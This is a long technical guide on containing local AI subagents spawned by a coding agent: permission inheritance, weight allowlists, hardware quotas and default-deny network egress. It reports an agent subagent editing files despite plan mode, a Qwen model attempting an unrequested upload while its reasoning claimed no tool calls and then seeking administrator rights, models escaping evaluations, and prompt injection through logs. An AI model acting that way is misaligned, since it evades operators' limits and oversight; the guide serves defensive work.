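OpenCode, an open-source coding harness, also has a plan mode, in which the agent may read a project but not change it. In 2026 users reported that an agent in plan mode could start a subagent that edited files. One of them traced the fault to the code that starts subagents, which gave each subagent its own default permissions and did not pass on the parent's ban on editing. According to the report, the parent model's displayed reasoning mentioned this.

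According to a test written to reproduce the fault, OpenCode combined a filtered copy of the parent's permissions with the subagent's own, but the result left out plan mode's ban on editing. A fix has to carry that ban into the subagent's permissions, and the test passes if the subagent is denied both editing and writing whenever the parent is in plan mode.

*Subagent readonly flag doesn't work*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a similar problem in version 2.4.21. The user marked a subagent as read-only and asked it to edit code, and it did. One user's report is weak evidence about Cursor in general, but it suggests that the mistake is easy to make.

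In OpenCode, ordinary use of a working tool removed the limit. The fault did not depend on where the model ran, so a subagent on a hosted model could also have edited the files.

The team can check its own harness in a few minutes by putting the parent in read-only mode, asking it to delegate a change to a scratch file, and then looking at the file. The agent's account is not enough, since a subagent may misreport a refusal or make the change with a different tool. The check is worth repeating for each type of subagent and after each update.

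### What the parent's provider can still do

The provider of a hosted parent model sees the delegation request, so it can screen the task, and the parent model can decline to write it. If the parent asked the log reader to search the server for passwords, Anthropic could intervene before the local model received anything. This works only when the wording reveals the task's purpose.

The provider has a second chance to inspect the subagent's work when the harness adds the subagent's answer to the parent's next request. How much that answer contains depends on the harness. ZeroClaw returns only the subagent's final message. Hermes returns a summary, but it also writes a live log of the subagent's messages, tool calls and results, and gives the parent the file's location. Nous Research states that Hermes sends model requests only to the provider the user configured, so a local subagent's log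 stays on the machine unless the hosted parent opens it.

Letting the parent read the full log gives the parent and its provider a better chance of noticing trouble, but it also sends the provider data that the team may have used a local model to protect. If the parent starts the local model from the shell, the provider receives the command and whatever the program prints, which could be one line or the entire session.

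A subagent's report may also pass instructions that an attacker planted in the logs to a parent that holds a repository token. Claude Code scans reports for text that imitates its own system messages and labels each report as subagent output with no authority from the user. Anthropic cautions that the scan doesn't determine whether the content is malicious and is no substitute for restricting what a subagent can access.

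### Relying on the parent to pass limits on

Another approach is to train the parent not to ask another agent to do what it isn't allowed to do itself, and to include the user's limits in every task it delegates. If the parent did this reliably, it could work on every route, including those the harness can't control, because the same model writes the delegation request, the shell command and the script.

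Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules for their models contain parts of this idea. According to Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), Claude relates to agents it directs as an operator or user relates to Claude. If an agent relays an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that someone approved, and delegation cannot expand the authority to approve. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) asks its models to work within an agreed scope, which covers the sub-goals they may pursue, acceptable side effects and when they must stop for approval.

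These texts describe how the companies want their models to behave, but they aren't evidence that the models behave that way. Each text also applies only to its company's own models, so a team that pairs a hosted Claude parent with another developer's open-weight model as the subagent can't assume that the subagent has learned the same rules.

Even a parent agent that follows its own limits has to write them down for its subagents, because most subagents start with an empty conversation. Nous Research's *Delegation & Parallel Work* advises always passing constraints explicitly. Anthropic's manual instead suggests that most project rules don't need to reach the subagents that start without them, because the main conversation still has the rules when it reads the results. That is reasonable for a rule about the answer, such as which format to use, but not for a rule about conduct, such as leaving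 the customer database alone, because the subagent may already have opened the database by the time the parent reads its report.

A rule in a project instruction file is more likely to reach a subagent than one typed earlier in the conversation. Claude Code gives these files to most subagents, although two built-in types start without them and a subagent's definition can leave them out. Hermes also adds them to each subagent's instructions when it has the project directory's path.

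OpenClaw can instead fork the parent's conversation, which means copying all of it to the subagent. This passes on every instruction still in the conversation, along with any confidential text. If the conversation is too long, OpenClaw starts the subagent with an empty one and attaches a note. Anyone relying on the fork to pass on a safety rule would need to check for that note. Claude Code also has forks, but they run on the parent's model, so they can't pass rules to a local model.

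A test of this approach has to measure separately how often the parent includes the rule and how often the subagent obeys it. Irregular's experiments, in which GLM-5.3 repeatedly broke an explicit prohibition, concern only obedience.

The team could give the parent the rule about the customer database and then ask it to investigate fifty old failures, some of which involve the database. Someone would then read the fifty tasks the parent writes for its subagents and count how many include the full rule, weaken it ("avoid the database where possible") or omit it. Some runs should place the rule early in a long conversation, where the parent is more likely to lose it. In a second set of runs, every task would include the correct rule, and the team would count how often the subagents break it.

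Suppose the parent included the rule 90% of the time and the subagent obeyed it 95% of the time when included. The subagent would then receive and obey the rule in about 86% of jobs (0.90 × 0.95). Many of the remaining jobs would do no damage, because the subagent would have no reason to open the database. But the team would be depending on that, and an attacker who can write to the logs could add an entry that gives the subagent a reason to open it.

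### The log reader's routes and limits

The table applies this to the team's server, assuming the team hasn't yet added any operating-system limits. The "spoken rule" is an instruction that exists only in the parent's conversation, such as the one about the database.

| How the local model starts | The harness's limits on tools | The spoken rule | What the parent's provider receives |
|---|---|---|---|
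| Delegation tool | Apply as far as the harness passes them on | Arrives if the parent writes it into the task or forks the conversation | The task and the returned answer |
| Direct request to the local model server | Do not cover a separate program that acts on the reply | Arrives if the request includes it | The command that sent the request, and its output |
| Second harness or script, started from the shell | Do not apply; the new program has its own settings | Arrives if the parent includes it in the new program's instructions | The command and whatever the program prints |
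| Scheduled job | Depend on the settings for scheduled runs | Arrives if the stored task includes it | The request to create the job, if the parent made it; later runs only if their output returns to a hosted model |

The setup in the first row gives the team the most control. The team could define a log-reader type that can read and search files but has no shell or delegation tool, fix its model in the configuration, and forbid the parent to start any other type. The team would then run the scratch-file check on that type and add a second file outside the log directory to see whether the subagent can read it.

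The harness determines whether a team can run a subagent on a local model with fewer tools than its parent. Hermes can send subagents to a local server, but its delegation tool gives them the parent's tools. Claude Code can narrow the tools, but the only models named in its manual are Claude models, so a team using it may have to start the local model from the shell.

The coding agent also needs a shell to run the tests, so it can still use the other routes in the table. A harness rule against the usual command for starting a model would prevent accidents, but it wouldn't reliably stop the parent from starting a model some other way. For those routes, the team has to limit the account, files and hardware that any program on the server can use.

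## Limiting the hardware, weights and programs a model needs

A local subagent can run only if some program loads a file of weights into memory and runs calculations on it. An operator can withhold the weights, the program or the hardware, or ration the memory and processor time. These limits can cover a model whether a script or the harness starts it. How well they work depends largely on the model's size.

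### Estimating the memory

A model's weights take up this much memory:

bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, and quantisation commonly cuts this to 4. A 30-billion-parameter model then needs 30 × 4 ÷ 8 = 15 GB instead of 60 GB, so it fits on the team's 24 GB card.

The model also needs working memory, mostly to store results for each token in its context. In the standard design, each token takes 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number. Heads are parallel units that relate each token to the others. A typical 30-billion-parameter model from 2025 might have 64 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, at 2 bytes each. That is about 0.26 MB per token, or 8 GB for a context of 30,000 tokens. Adding the weights brings the total to 23 GB, which nearly fills the card. A context of 100,000 tokens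 would need 26 GB for working memory alone. Many newer designs store much less per token, but a team with a very large log may still have to feed it to the model in pieces.

Model files tend to be somewhat larger than the formula predicts because quantisation keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. The formula gives 60 GB for a 119-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, but the file in BatiAI's *Mistral Small 4 119B GGUF* is 68 GB.

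A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter needs about 500 GB of memory. The programmer Simon Willison relays a report that Kimi K2, a model of that size, runs at 4 bits on two Apple computers with 512 GB of memory each. Mistral Large 4, with 1.1 trillion parameters, would need about 550 GB. Bartlett (2026) reports in *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can* that the smallest version of Mistral Large 4 is 233 GB, which works out to 1.7 bits per parameter. Bartlett says even that version is for servers, not for a home machine with a 24 GB graphics card and 64 GB of ordinary memory.

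Reports of GLM-5.3's size differ, but the best-supported figure is 753 billion parameters. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI hardware, reports 753,329,940,480 parameters in the published files of GLM-5.2, and Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models, also gives 753 billion on its GLM-5.3 page. The 744 billion figure sometimes given is Z.ai's headline number for the earlier GLM-5. GLM-5.3 Flash, a separate model, has 320 billion parameters, according to the cloud company Vultr.

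At 4 bits, GLM-5.3 needs about 377 GB. Yotta Labs (2026), a cloud vendor, lists eight H200 data-centre cards for GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, or four at 4 bits. Each H200 has 141 GB, so four have 564 GB, which is more than enough for GLM-5.3's weights at 4 bits. GLM-5.3 uses only 40 billion of its parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. This makes it faster but doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because the next token may use different parameters.

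### An approved list of weights

The team already has a record of each model it has tested, with a hash of every file. To enforce this record, the team can keep the approved files in a folder that only an administrator can change, and run the model server under an account that can't read any other weights. The hash check at start-up should stop the server if a file doesn't match its recorded hash.

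In *What Are the Key Risks of Deploying Local AI Agents*, an article from the security company Prelude, Singlemann recommends getting weights from approved, signed sources and accepting only the safetensors format. Safetensors files hold only numbers and descriptive data, whereas loading some older formats can run code hidden in the file. Singlemann also cites research in which a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, survived fine-tuning. A team that trains its own version of an approved model should therefore check where the original came from and hash the result.

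File names are no substitute for hashes, because a file can be renamed without changing its hash. For example, a 4.11 GB file that AlSamCur123 offers on the Hugging Face page *Mistral3Instruct* had a different name when it was first uploaded.

The check is quick, since a modern processor can usually hash a 15 GB file in under a minute. Waiting for approval takes longer. A developer who wants to compare five small models needs five approvals, and each update to an approved model needs another. A separate test machine with no credentials or customer data would let developers try models before anyone approves them.

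The list restricts only the server program that checks it. If the coding agent can use its own account to obtain weights and a program to run them, it can load a model the team has never reviewed.

### Blocked downloads and restricted programs

Some programs download weights themselves. Unsloth, which publishes quantised models, shows in its guide to Mistral Medium 3.5 how to run the model directly from Hugging Face with llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program. The team can block its server's access to the main model hubs and copy approved files from an internal store instead.

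Blocking model hubs may break legitimate work, because programmers also use them for datasets and for the tiny models that some automated tests download. An internal copy of those files avoids the problem, but somebody has to maintain it. The block also covers only the listed hubs, and weights are ordinary files that any website or software package can carry. Network rules that permit only named destinations, which the next section covers, block more of these sources.

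Restricting programs is harder on a machine used for programming. In *LLM Locked in?*, msandbu names thirteen products that can run models, from Ollama to vLLM, and presents them as only a few of those available. A list of banned programs would soon be out of date. An allowlist, under which the operating system runs only approved programs, is stronger. It suits the log reader's account, which needs the model server and perhaps a file-search tool.

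A strict allowlist would stop a coding agent from doing its job, because the agent regularly compiles and runs new code. A looser one that permits Python and a compiler would also permit the tools needed to run a model. Allowlists make more sense on office laptops and production servers, where nobody has a reason to run newly written programs.

### Access to the graphics card

On Linux, programs reach a graphics card through special files with ordinary file permissions. Nvidia's driver normally lets every account open these files. The team can restrict them to the account that runs the approved model server, so the coding agent can send that server a task but can't load another model onto the card. An agent running in a container, an isolated environment for programs, has no access to the card unless someone grants it.

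If the team's own software uses the graphics card, the restriction prevents the agent from running tests that need the card. The team could give those tests a separate account and a fixed time slot when the log reader isn't running. The restriction also gives the team some privacy. Singlemann describes LeftoverLocals, a flaw that could let data leak from one program to another through the memory of some graphics processors. Keeping other programs off the card reduces exposure to such flaws, though the team still has to update the driver.

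A model can still run on the ordinary processor without a graphics card, and Unsloth's guide gives a setting that builds llama.cpp to do this. The team therefore also has to ration the server's main memory and processor.

### Quotas on memory and processor time

Linux can cap the memory and processor time available to a group of programs, including any programs they start. A cap set by an administrator applies whether an agent starts a model through the delegation tool, a shell command or a scheduled job that runs in the same group.

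Suppose the team gives the coding agent 8 GB of memory. With 4-bit weights, a 7-billion-parameter model needs 3.5 GB for its weights and fits easily, but a 27-billion-parameter model needs 13.5 GB and won't fit. Some programs can reread weights from disk as they go, so the larger model may run extremely slowly instead of failing.

The cap also limits the agent's builds and tests, which may crash with confusing errors when they reach it. The team should measure the heaviest build it needs to run and set the cap a little above that. If that build takes 20 GB, the cap will be too high to exclude a 30-billion-parameter model. Moving heavy builds to another machine would allow a lower cap on the agent's machine.

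A processor quota slows everything the agent does, including its tests. With a deadline, it can also lower the quality of a model's work, since many models give better answers when they write out long reasoning first. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports in *Qwen3.8 27B* that this single-card model scores 20 on the company's Intelligence Index at the highest reasoning setting and 10 with reasoning off. The team can also limit the approved log reader, for example to one job at a time, a context of 30,000 tokens and an hour to finish.

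Memory quotas of this kind usually don't cover the graphics card's memory. Some data-centre cards can be split into parts with fixed amounts of memory, but consumer cards generally can't, so on the team's server it is simpler to control who may use the card at all.

### How slowly a model runs on an ordinary processor

To produce each token, a computer must read all the weights the model uses from memory. The model's top speed is therefore roughly the memory's transfer rate divided by the size of those weights. An ordinary desktop computer can read about 80 GB per second, which limits a 13.5 GB model to around 6 tokens per second. Memory on a fast 24 GB gaming card is more than ten times faster, so the same model could reach about 70 tokens per second.

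Artificial Analysis measured Qwen3.8 27B at 64 tokens per second and an average of 28.8 minutes per task on its index. At 6 tokens per second, the same output would take about five hours. That would be too slow for a person waiting at a keyboard, but an agent that starts at midnight could finish by morning.

Smaller models can run quickly even on limited hardware. Intelligibberish's *Open-Weight LLM Showdown Week 16* (2026) reports that E2B, one of Google's small Gemma models, needs about 1.5 GB of memory and produces more than 60 tokens per second on modest devices, and recommends it for phones. No practical memory cap on a coding server would exclude a model that small.

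Large models can also run on less than a data-centre machine if it has enough main memory. Intelligibberish's *Open-Weight LLM Showdown Week 6* (2026) describes a heavily compressed GLM-5 running on one 24 GB card with 300 GB of main memory, at fewer than ten tokens per second. Although the blog calls this a proof of concept, the team still has to count the server's main memory as well as the card's. A database server with 512 GB of main memory could hold a model too large for a much better graphics card.

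### What a single consumer card can do in 2026

The table shows November scores on the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and factual knowledge. Except for the score with reasoning off, the figures for open-weight models come from Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*. The hosted model's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. The memory column is calculated with the formula and excludes working memory.

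| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (hosted) | Not published | Not known | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 20 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 375 billion | 188 GB | 18 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, reasoning off | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 10 |

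The single-card model is far behind the hosted one, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-6 Astra with a newer version. A 4-bit copy on the team's card might do even worse.

The gap looks smaller when measured in time. Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming card could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Its data end in August 2025, and it assumed a card with more memory than the team's. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported that Qwen3.5 27B had matched GPT-5 at its medium setting, about eight months after GPT-5's release.

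Qwen3.8 27B appeared in August. Willison (2026) called it "truly astonishing" because it scored 52 on the index, one point behind GLM-5.2, a model 28 times its size. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) had found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, a hosted model that was 3.4 months older. Adding the two months from June to August puts the best single-card model a little over five months behind on that index. Using a different index, Epoch AI found that open-weight models of any size trailed closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026.

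The five-month lag is probably an underestimate for work like the team's. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. On Artificial Analysis's tests, Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 against GLM-5.3's 60 in August, and 20 against 32 in November. The tests changed in September and existing models' scores fell sharply, so the August and November scores are not on the same scale, but comparing the two models on each set of tests is still informative.

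Small models are also weaker at recalling facts. On a test that penalises wrong answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. This matters little for the log reader, because its input contains the relevant text. None of these tests measures hacking directly.

Hardware limits keep the strongest open-weight models off the team's server. Kimi K3, for example, needs at least 64 data-centre processors, according to Yotta Labs. But these limits don't stop a parent agent from using rented machines if it has a cloud account or a means of payment. The team has to control access to those machines through credentials, while rules on chips and cloud services are up to governments.

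A fixed memory limit also protects less as small models improve. In May, Intelligibberish saw a widening gap between the best open-weight models and those that run on a desktop, but three months later Qwen3.8 27B came close to GLM-5.2. In April, Gemma 4 31B, which needs about 15 GB at 4 bits, was one of the two leading models under 32 billion parameters. By November, K2 Horizon 7B, which needs 3.5 GB, had overtaken it, with a score of 263 to Gemma's 254 on another general index in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*. A memory cap that excluded the best small models in spring would have let an equally able one through by autumn, so the team should reconsider its cap every few months.

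### Noticing unapproved models

The team can compare the server with the approved list. Besides the hashes, the list should include each model's location on the disk, the account that may run it, and the person responsible. Anything found that is not on the list needs an explanation, though it will often be a colleague's innocent experiment.

A file scan can look for common weight formats such as GGUF and safetensors. Searching by file name alone misses many weight files, because some programs use names that don't show the format. Ollama, for example, names each weight file after its hash. The scan should therefore also read the first few bytes of every large file, since a GGUF file begins with those four letters. The team can then identify exact copies by comparing hashes with those on model hubs. If someone has fine-tuned the model or compressed it again, the hash will be new, and the team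 will learn only that the file isn't on its list.

Scans also raise false alarms. A safetensors file may hold a harmless image classifier that the team's product uses. A scan for all files over 1 GB will also flag database backups and disk images, and a team that has to dismiss forty of those each week may stop reading the results.

The graphics driver can reveal a model in use by listing the programs on the card and how much memory each one holds. A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits occupies at least 13.5 GB while loaded, which is easy to notice if nothing else on the server normally uses the card. The team should check every minute or so, because Ollama by default unloads a model after five minutes without a request. A model running on the CPU is harder to recognise, since a long test run also uses a lot of memory and processor time.

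Singlemann recommends making sure that endpoint monitoring, which records what programs do on each machine, covers AI agents. The article gives no figures for how often this monitoring detects an unapproved model. Prelude is a security company, so its general advice is weak evidence that any particular product works.

To measure its detection rate, the team could place twenty harmless test models on the server, in different formats and sizes and under different accounts, and run half of them briefly. It would then count how many the alert reviewer reports within a day. If the reviewer reports 18, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The team should also count the false alarms over the same period and check which models went unreported. If those were all small models running on the processor, a better file scanner would help only with the copies on disk, and a lower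 memory cap might do more.

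## Limiting what a local subagent can reach over the network

A model that a scan misses can do much less harm if the programs acting on its output can't reach the network. A network limit also guards against harm from approved models, which can behave in ways no test revealed.

### How a model's output becomes a connection

A file of weights can't open a network connection. As Bartlett explains, it holds numbers, and the server program that loads it takes tokens in and sends tokens out. A connection starts when a harness acts on the model's output with a shell, a page-fetching tool or a browser, each of which has the machine's network access. A local model used for chat without tools can't upload anything. The server program may make its own connections, for example to download weights, so it needs a network rule too.

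Caimito Agile Life's *The Agent Escaped. Who Left the Door Open?* (2026) gives an example similar to the team's log job. An assistant that summarises failed backups has a general command tool on a diagnostics machine. That machine also has a program for logging in to other machines and an identity that a gateway accepts. The assistant can therefore reach a database server that has no public address, although nobody meant to give it access.

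Operating systems apply network rules to accounts, containers and programs, regardless of which model's output led to a command. If the log reader's tools run inside the parent's harness, they normally have the parent's network access, so the team has to run the log reader in a separate container to give it less.

### The upload attempt that Cohere blocked

On October 26, 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model Alibaba had released in August, had tried to upload data during a task that didn't call for it. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, says the model has 125 billion parameters and describes compressed copies of 72.5 GB and 78.9 GB, far too big for the team's card.

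*Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) describes how Cohere ran the model on CTI-REALM, Microsoft's benchmark for AI agents that do a security analyst's work. The model had to write a rule that detects when someone downloads a malicious script with curl, a common file-transfer program, and then runs it. Instead, it inspected temporary files, checked which utilities the machine had, and read the settings for looking up network names. It then tried to upload a fixed test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket, a kind of online folder, in Beijing. The string included none of the information the model had just gathered.

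The model had written in its reasoning text that it would make no tool calls, so anyone monitoring only that text would have missed the attempted upload. The upload failed because Cohere's isolated test environment had no route to the internet. Cohere warned that on a developer's laptop with normal network access, the request would have reached the server before anyone noticed (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*).

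Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000 across its tests, and when it reran the same prompt, the model wrote a normal detection rule.

To look for the trigger, Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command and had it write the rest hundreds of times. Between 23% and 36% of the completions used the address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to a file, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%. These figures don't measure how often the model would begin such a command itself, because Cohere supplied the beginning each time.

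Cohere has a commercial interest in the finding. It sells its own models to businesses and governments in competition with Qwen, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), which also reports that Alibaba was not immediately available for comment. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* uses the case to challenge the belief that data can't leave a company that runs the weights on its own servers. Cohere also uses the post to promote its models and to ask governments whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models running on government computers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026).

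The published evidence also has gaps. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, Cornelißen (2026) relays the objection that Cohere released only one record of the behaviour, and that the record ends before the result of the call. Cohere published no comparison with other models, so nobody knows whether Qwen is unusual. Franzen later queried the bucket, and Alibaba's service reported that it didn't exist, though it may have existed when Cohere ran the test.

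Outside researchers mostly think a quirk of training is more likely than intent. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*, explains how it could arise. Companies train agents in thousands of practice environments and reward them for completing tasks. If those environments regularly saved files to Alibaba's cloud, a model could learn to do the same by default. Owen (2026), in *What Cohere's Qwen egress finding means for self-hosters*, reports that Zenity Labs, which studied the findings, also believes the cause was a harmless leftover from training. A sceptic who went through Cohere's records found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

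The training explanation fits better than some critics' suggestion that the model was trying out the rule it had to write. Franzen points out that the rule concerned downloads, whereas the model attempted an upload. The addresses from Cohere's follow-up tests also included Amazon and Microsoft hosts and obvious placeholders, which further supports the training explanation. Cohere says it can't determine the cause, and its co-founder Ivan Zhang says the company's own models have picked up strange habits in training.

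The cause matters for judging Alibaba but much less for setting up a server, because a model that habitually uploads files could send a customer record as easily as a test string.

### What testing can show about rare behaviour

If a model does something with probability *p* on each call, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* calls is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This assumes that the calls are independent. At exactly one in 100,000, the results are:

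| Calls in the test | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

Even a test of 1,000 calls would therefore miss the behaviour about 99 times out of 100. Running 300,000 calls at ten seconds each would take the team's graphics card about 35 days. Cohere's figure is an upper limit, so the number of calls needed may be higher.

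The risk in use grows with the number of calls. A log reader that makes forty calls a night makes 14,600 a year, which gives about a 14% chance of at least one such attempt in a year. Constantin reports Cohere's example of a service that handles 10 million agent turns a week and could see up to 100 attempts weekly.

Even 300,000 clean calls would be evidence only about tasks like those tested. The Qwen model made its attempt during a file-transfer task, and a test using only failed-build logs might never trigger the same behavior.

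Testing is still needed to find out whether a model does the job, which mistakes it makes often, and which destinations it needs. It can't replace a network block, because no practical test can rule out a rare action. A network rule is much easier to check, since a correctly installed rule applies equally to the first attempt and the 300,000th.

### Setting up default-deny egress

Egress is network traffic that leaves a machine or an isolated environment. Default-deny egress blocks all of it except connections to destinations that someone has approved. The team can set it up in this order:

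1. Write down what the task has to reach. The log reader needs the approved model server, which is on the same machine, and nothing else.

2. Run the subagent's harness and tools in a container with no route out. The container can reach the model server through a Unix socket, a special file that programs on one machine use to exchange data. Ordinary file permissions determine who may use it.

3. Run the job. If it works, no destination needs adding. Many tasks that only read and summarise local files can stop here.

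4. If the job needs an outside service, add a proxy, a program that makes connections on the subagent's behalf after checking them against a list. The container should be able to reach the proxy and have no other way out.

5. Make each entry on the list as narrow as the task allows, and keep the list where the agent can't edit it.

6. Put any tool servers behind a proxy too. They run as separate programs, so a rule that covers only the agent doesn't limit their connections.

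7. Record blocked attempts and send someone an alert. A log reader that tries to contact an outside server has either a fault or a hostile instruction in its input.

The entries can be quite specific. NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent from making arbitrary outbound* (2026) describes the rules in NemoClaw, the company's software for running agents in a sandbox (an isolated environment). Each rule names a host, a port, the program making the connection, the type of web request and the path on the site. NemoClaw identifies the program by its location and hash. OpenShell, a related NVIDIA product, requires the host, port and program to match the same rule.

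Network rules that match by program work well for a fixed job but less well for a coding agent. If a rule allows Python to reach a package store, every Python script in that environment can reach it, including one the agent just wrote.

According to NVIDIA, OpenShell also blocks calls to outside model providers unless the operator lists them, and has a separate route for models that it manages. With this rule, the mistyped model name in the earlier OpenClaw example would cause an error instead of sending the logs to a provider.

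A team may not know which destinations its agents use. *Your AI Agent Has an Unsupervised Internet Connection* recommends running a proxy that only records connections, then turning the record into an allowlist. It also recommends keeping the allowlist in version control with the agent's code, so that a colleague reviews every addition. The proxy blocks nothing while it is recording, so the Qwen model's upload would have gone through. The team should therefore use invented data and a token with no real access until the allowlist is enforced. Somebody also has to ask why the agent used each recorded destination, because copying the whole record into the allowlist would approve any connections the agent shouldn't be making.

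### Name lookups, local services and other agents

Before a program connects to a named site, it usually queries a DNS server for the site's numeric address. The query can reach servers outside the organisation and contains whatever name the program looks up, so data can still get out this way if only web traffic is blocked. The log reader's container needs no DNS service. If a subagent uses a proxy, the proxy can check the requested name against its list before looking it up.

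A rule against internet traffic may not cover services on the same machine, so these need their own rule. The team's server might run the customer database, a test website and the software that controls its containers. Programs often trust connections from their own machine more than outside ones, and some require no password. The office network also needs a rule, since it may hold backups and internal websites. For rented cloud servers, Cornelißen advises blocking the address that hands out temporary access keys, the one the Qwen model favoured in Cohere's follow-up tests.

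In *The Sandboxed Local Agent*, Winkler describes such a setup on a Mac. The agent can read and write in one working folder and reach the local model server through a proxy. The instructions also include an optional block on name lookups. Winkler uses the Mac's built-in sandbox instead of a container or virtual machine to leave more memory for the model. All the tools Winkler considered had some security or design problem at the time. Winkler judged that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex would probably not work fully without internet access, which would be an obstacle for anyone who wants an entirely offline agent.

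Winkler also decided against OpenCode because it keeps one shared server running, which makes the boundary around an agent unclear. The same problem can arise whenever several agents run on one machine. If the log reader has no internet access but can send requests to the coding agent, which has some, text from the logs could leave through the coding agent. Shared folders and message queues can connect agents in the same way.

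The team can't remove this connection entirely, because the log reader has to send an answer to its parent. But the team can limit the connection to one short answer per job and block everything else between the two agents. The hosted parent will still send that answer to Anthropic, so a team that wants its log contents to stay on the server has to check each answer for them as well as restrict the network.

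### Testing that a rule blocks

Bartlett describes two ways of blocking an agent's network access that looked correct but had faults. The first used network settings in systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux machines. When applied from an ordinary user's account, two different settings did not stop the test agent from reaching the internet, and only one of them produced a log entry. The second was a firewall rule that blocked the agent but also refused the final packets of every other user's connections. It passed every test and stayed in force for about six hours, until the fault showed up in the kernel log.

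These failures suggest testing from inside the subagent's environment, under its own account, and also checking that traffic which should work still does. For the log reader, the team could use these checks:

| Attempt | Correct result |
|---|---|
| From the container, connect to a test server the team owns, by name and by numeric address | Fails, and the test server records nothing |
| From the container, look up an outside name | Fails, and no request leaves the machine |
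| From the container, connect to the database, the office network and the other agents | Fails |
| From the container, send a prompt to the approved model server | Works |
| From an ordinary account outside the container, connect to the same test server | Works |

The last check shows that the test server was running. If it wasn't, the first check would fail for the wrong reason. The test server's records matter because a program can report an error after some of its data has arrived. The team should also test both versions of internet addressing, IPv4 and IPv6, because a firewall may have separate rules for each.

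At least one check should go through the harness, with the model told to make the connection. This shows whether the harness runs its tools inside the container. The other checks should use a short script, because a model may refuse to connect or misreport the result.

Software updates and restarts can remove a rule that worked the day before. The script takes seconds, so the team can run it every time the container starts and refuse to start the log reader if a forbidden connection succeeds.

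### Where network rules stop helping

An agent can still leak confidential data to an allowed destination. The coding agent has to send prompts to its provider and code to the team's repository, and either connection could also carry a password. A proxy that can read the traffic may recognise known secrets, but it can't reliably recognise all confidential information or every form it might take. The next section discusses a proof about authorised destinations and ways to give an agent fewer secrets to send.

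Isolation has also failed against very capable models. Caimito Agile Life mentions cybersecurity evaluations in which models reached real systems outside their exercises. Anthropic reported that a misconfigured environment had left internet access open, the kind of mistake the checks above should catch. In the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI's research models exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure while running with reduced safeguards. Testing the intended rules would probably not have revealed those weaknesses.

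Constantin also reports that in a separate offline test, the container blocked an operation that needed administrator rights, and the Qwen model tried to obtain those rights another way. Getting them would not necessarily have let the model escape, since administrator rights inside a container don't automatically extend to the rest of the machine. But the attempt is a reason to give containers few privileges and install security updates promptly.

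A container shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine. A virtual machine runs its own copy of an operating system, so it is a stronger barrier, but it needs more memory. A separate computer with no network connection is stronger still. For a small model that reads logs, a well-maintained container is probably enough. If the team moved the job to a model as capable as GLM-5.3, a separate computer would be worth the expense.

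### The team's rules and the work they break

In words, the rules for the team's server could be:

- The log reader has no network access and can't look up names. It can send prompts to the approved model server through one socket.
- The model server accepts requests only through that socket and can't open connections. An administrator copies new weights onto the machine.
- The coding agent, with every program it starts, can connect only to the proxy.
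- The proxy allows the hosted model's provider, the team's code repository and an internal package store. It blocks everything else, including the customer database.
- Only an administrator can change these rules.

The coding agent starts the log reader through a small launcher program that creates the container with these settings. The agent should not control the container software directly, because that access often amounts to administrator rights.

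The third rule also covers local models that the coding agent starts from its shell. Such a model's tools could reach only the same three destinations as the parent. For network access, this satisfies constraint inheritance even on routes the harness can't control. Scheduled jobs need the same rule if they run under a different account.

These rules barely affect the log reader's work, but they hinder the coding agent considerably. *Network Sandbox for Claude Code Agents* (2026) reports that one developer's agents, run on local hardware, installed packages and downloaded files from various sites without asking. Much of that was ordinary programming work that default-deny rules would block.

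| Legitimate task | Why it fails | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a package the team hasn't used before | The internal store doesn't have it | A colleague reviews it and adds it to the store |
| Reading a library's documentation | The website isn't on the list | Keep a local copy, or use a research agent that has no access to the code |
| Testing a connection to a payment company | The company's test system isn't on the list | Simulate the service, or run those tests under another account |
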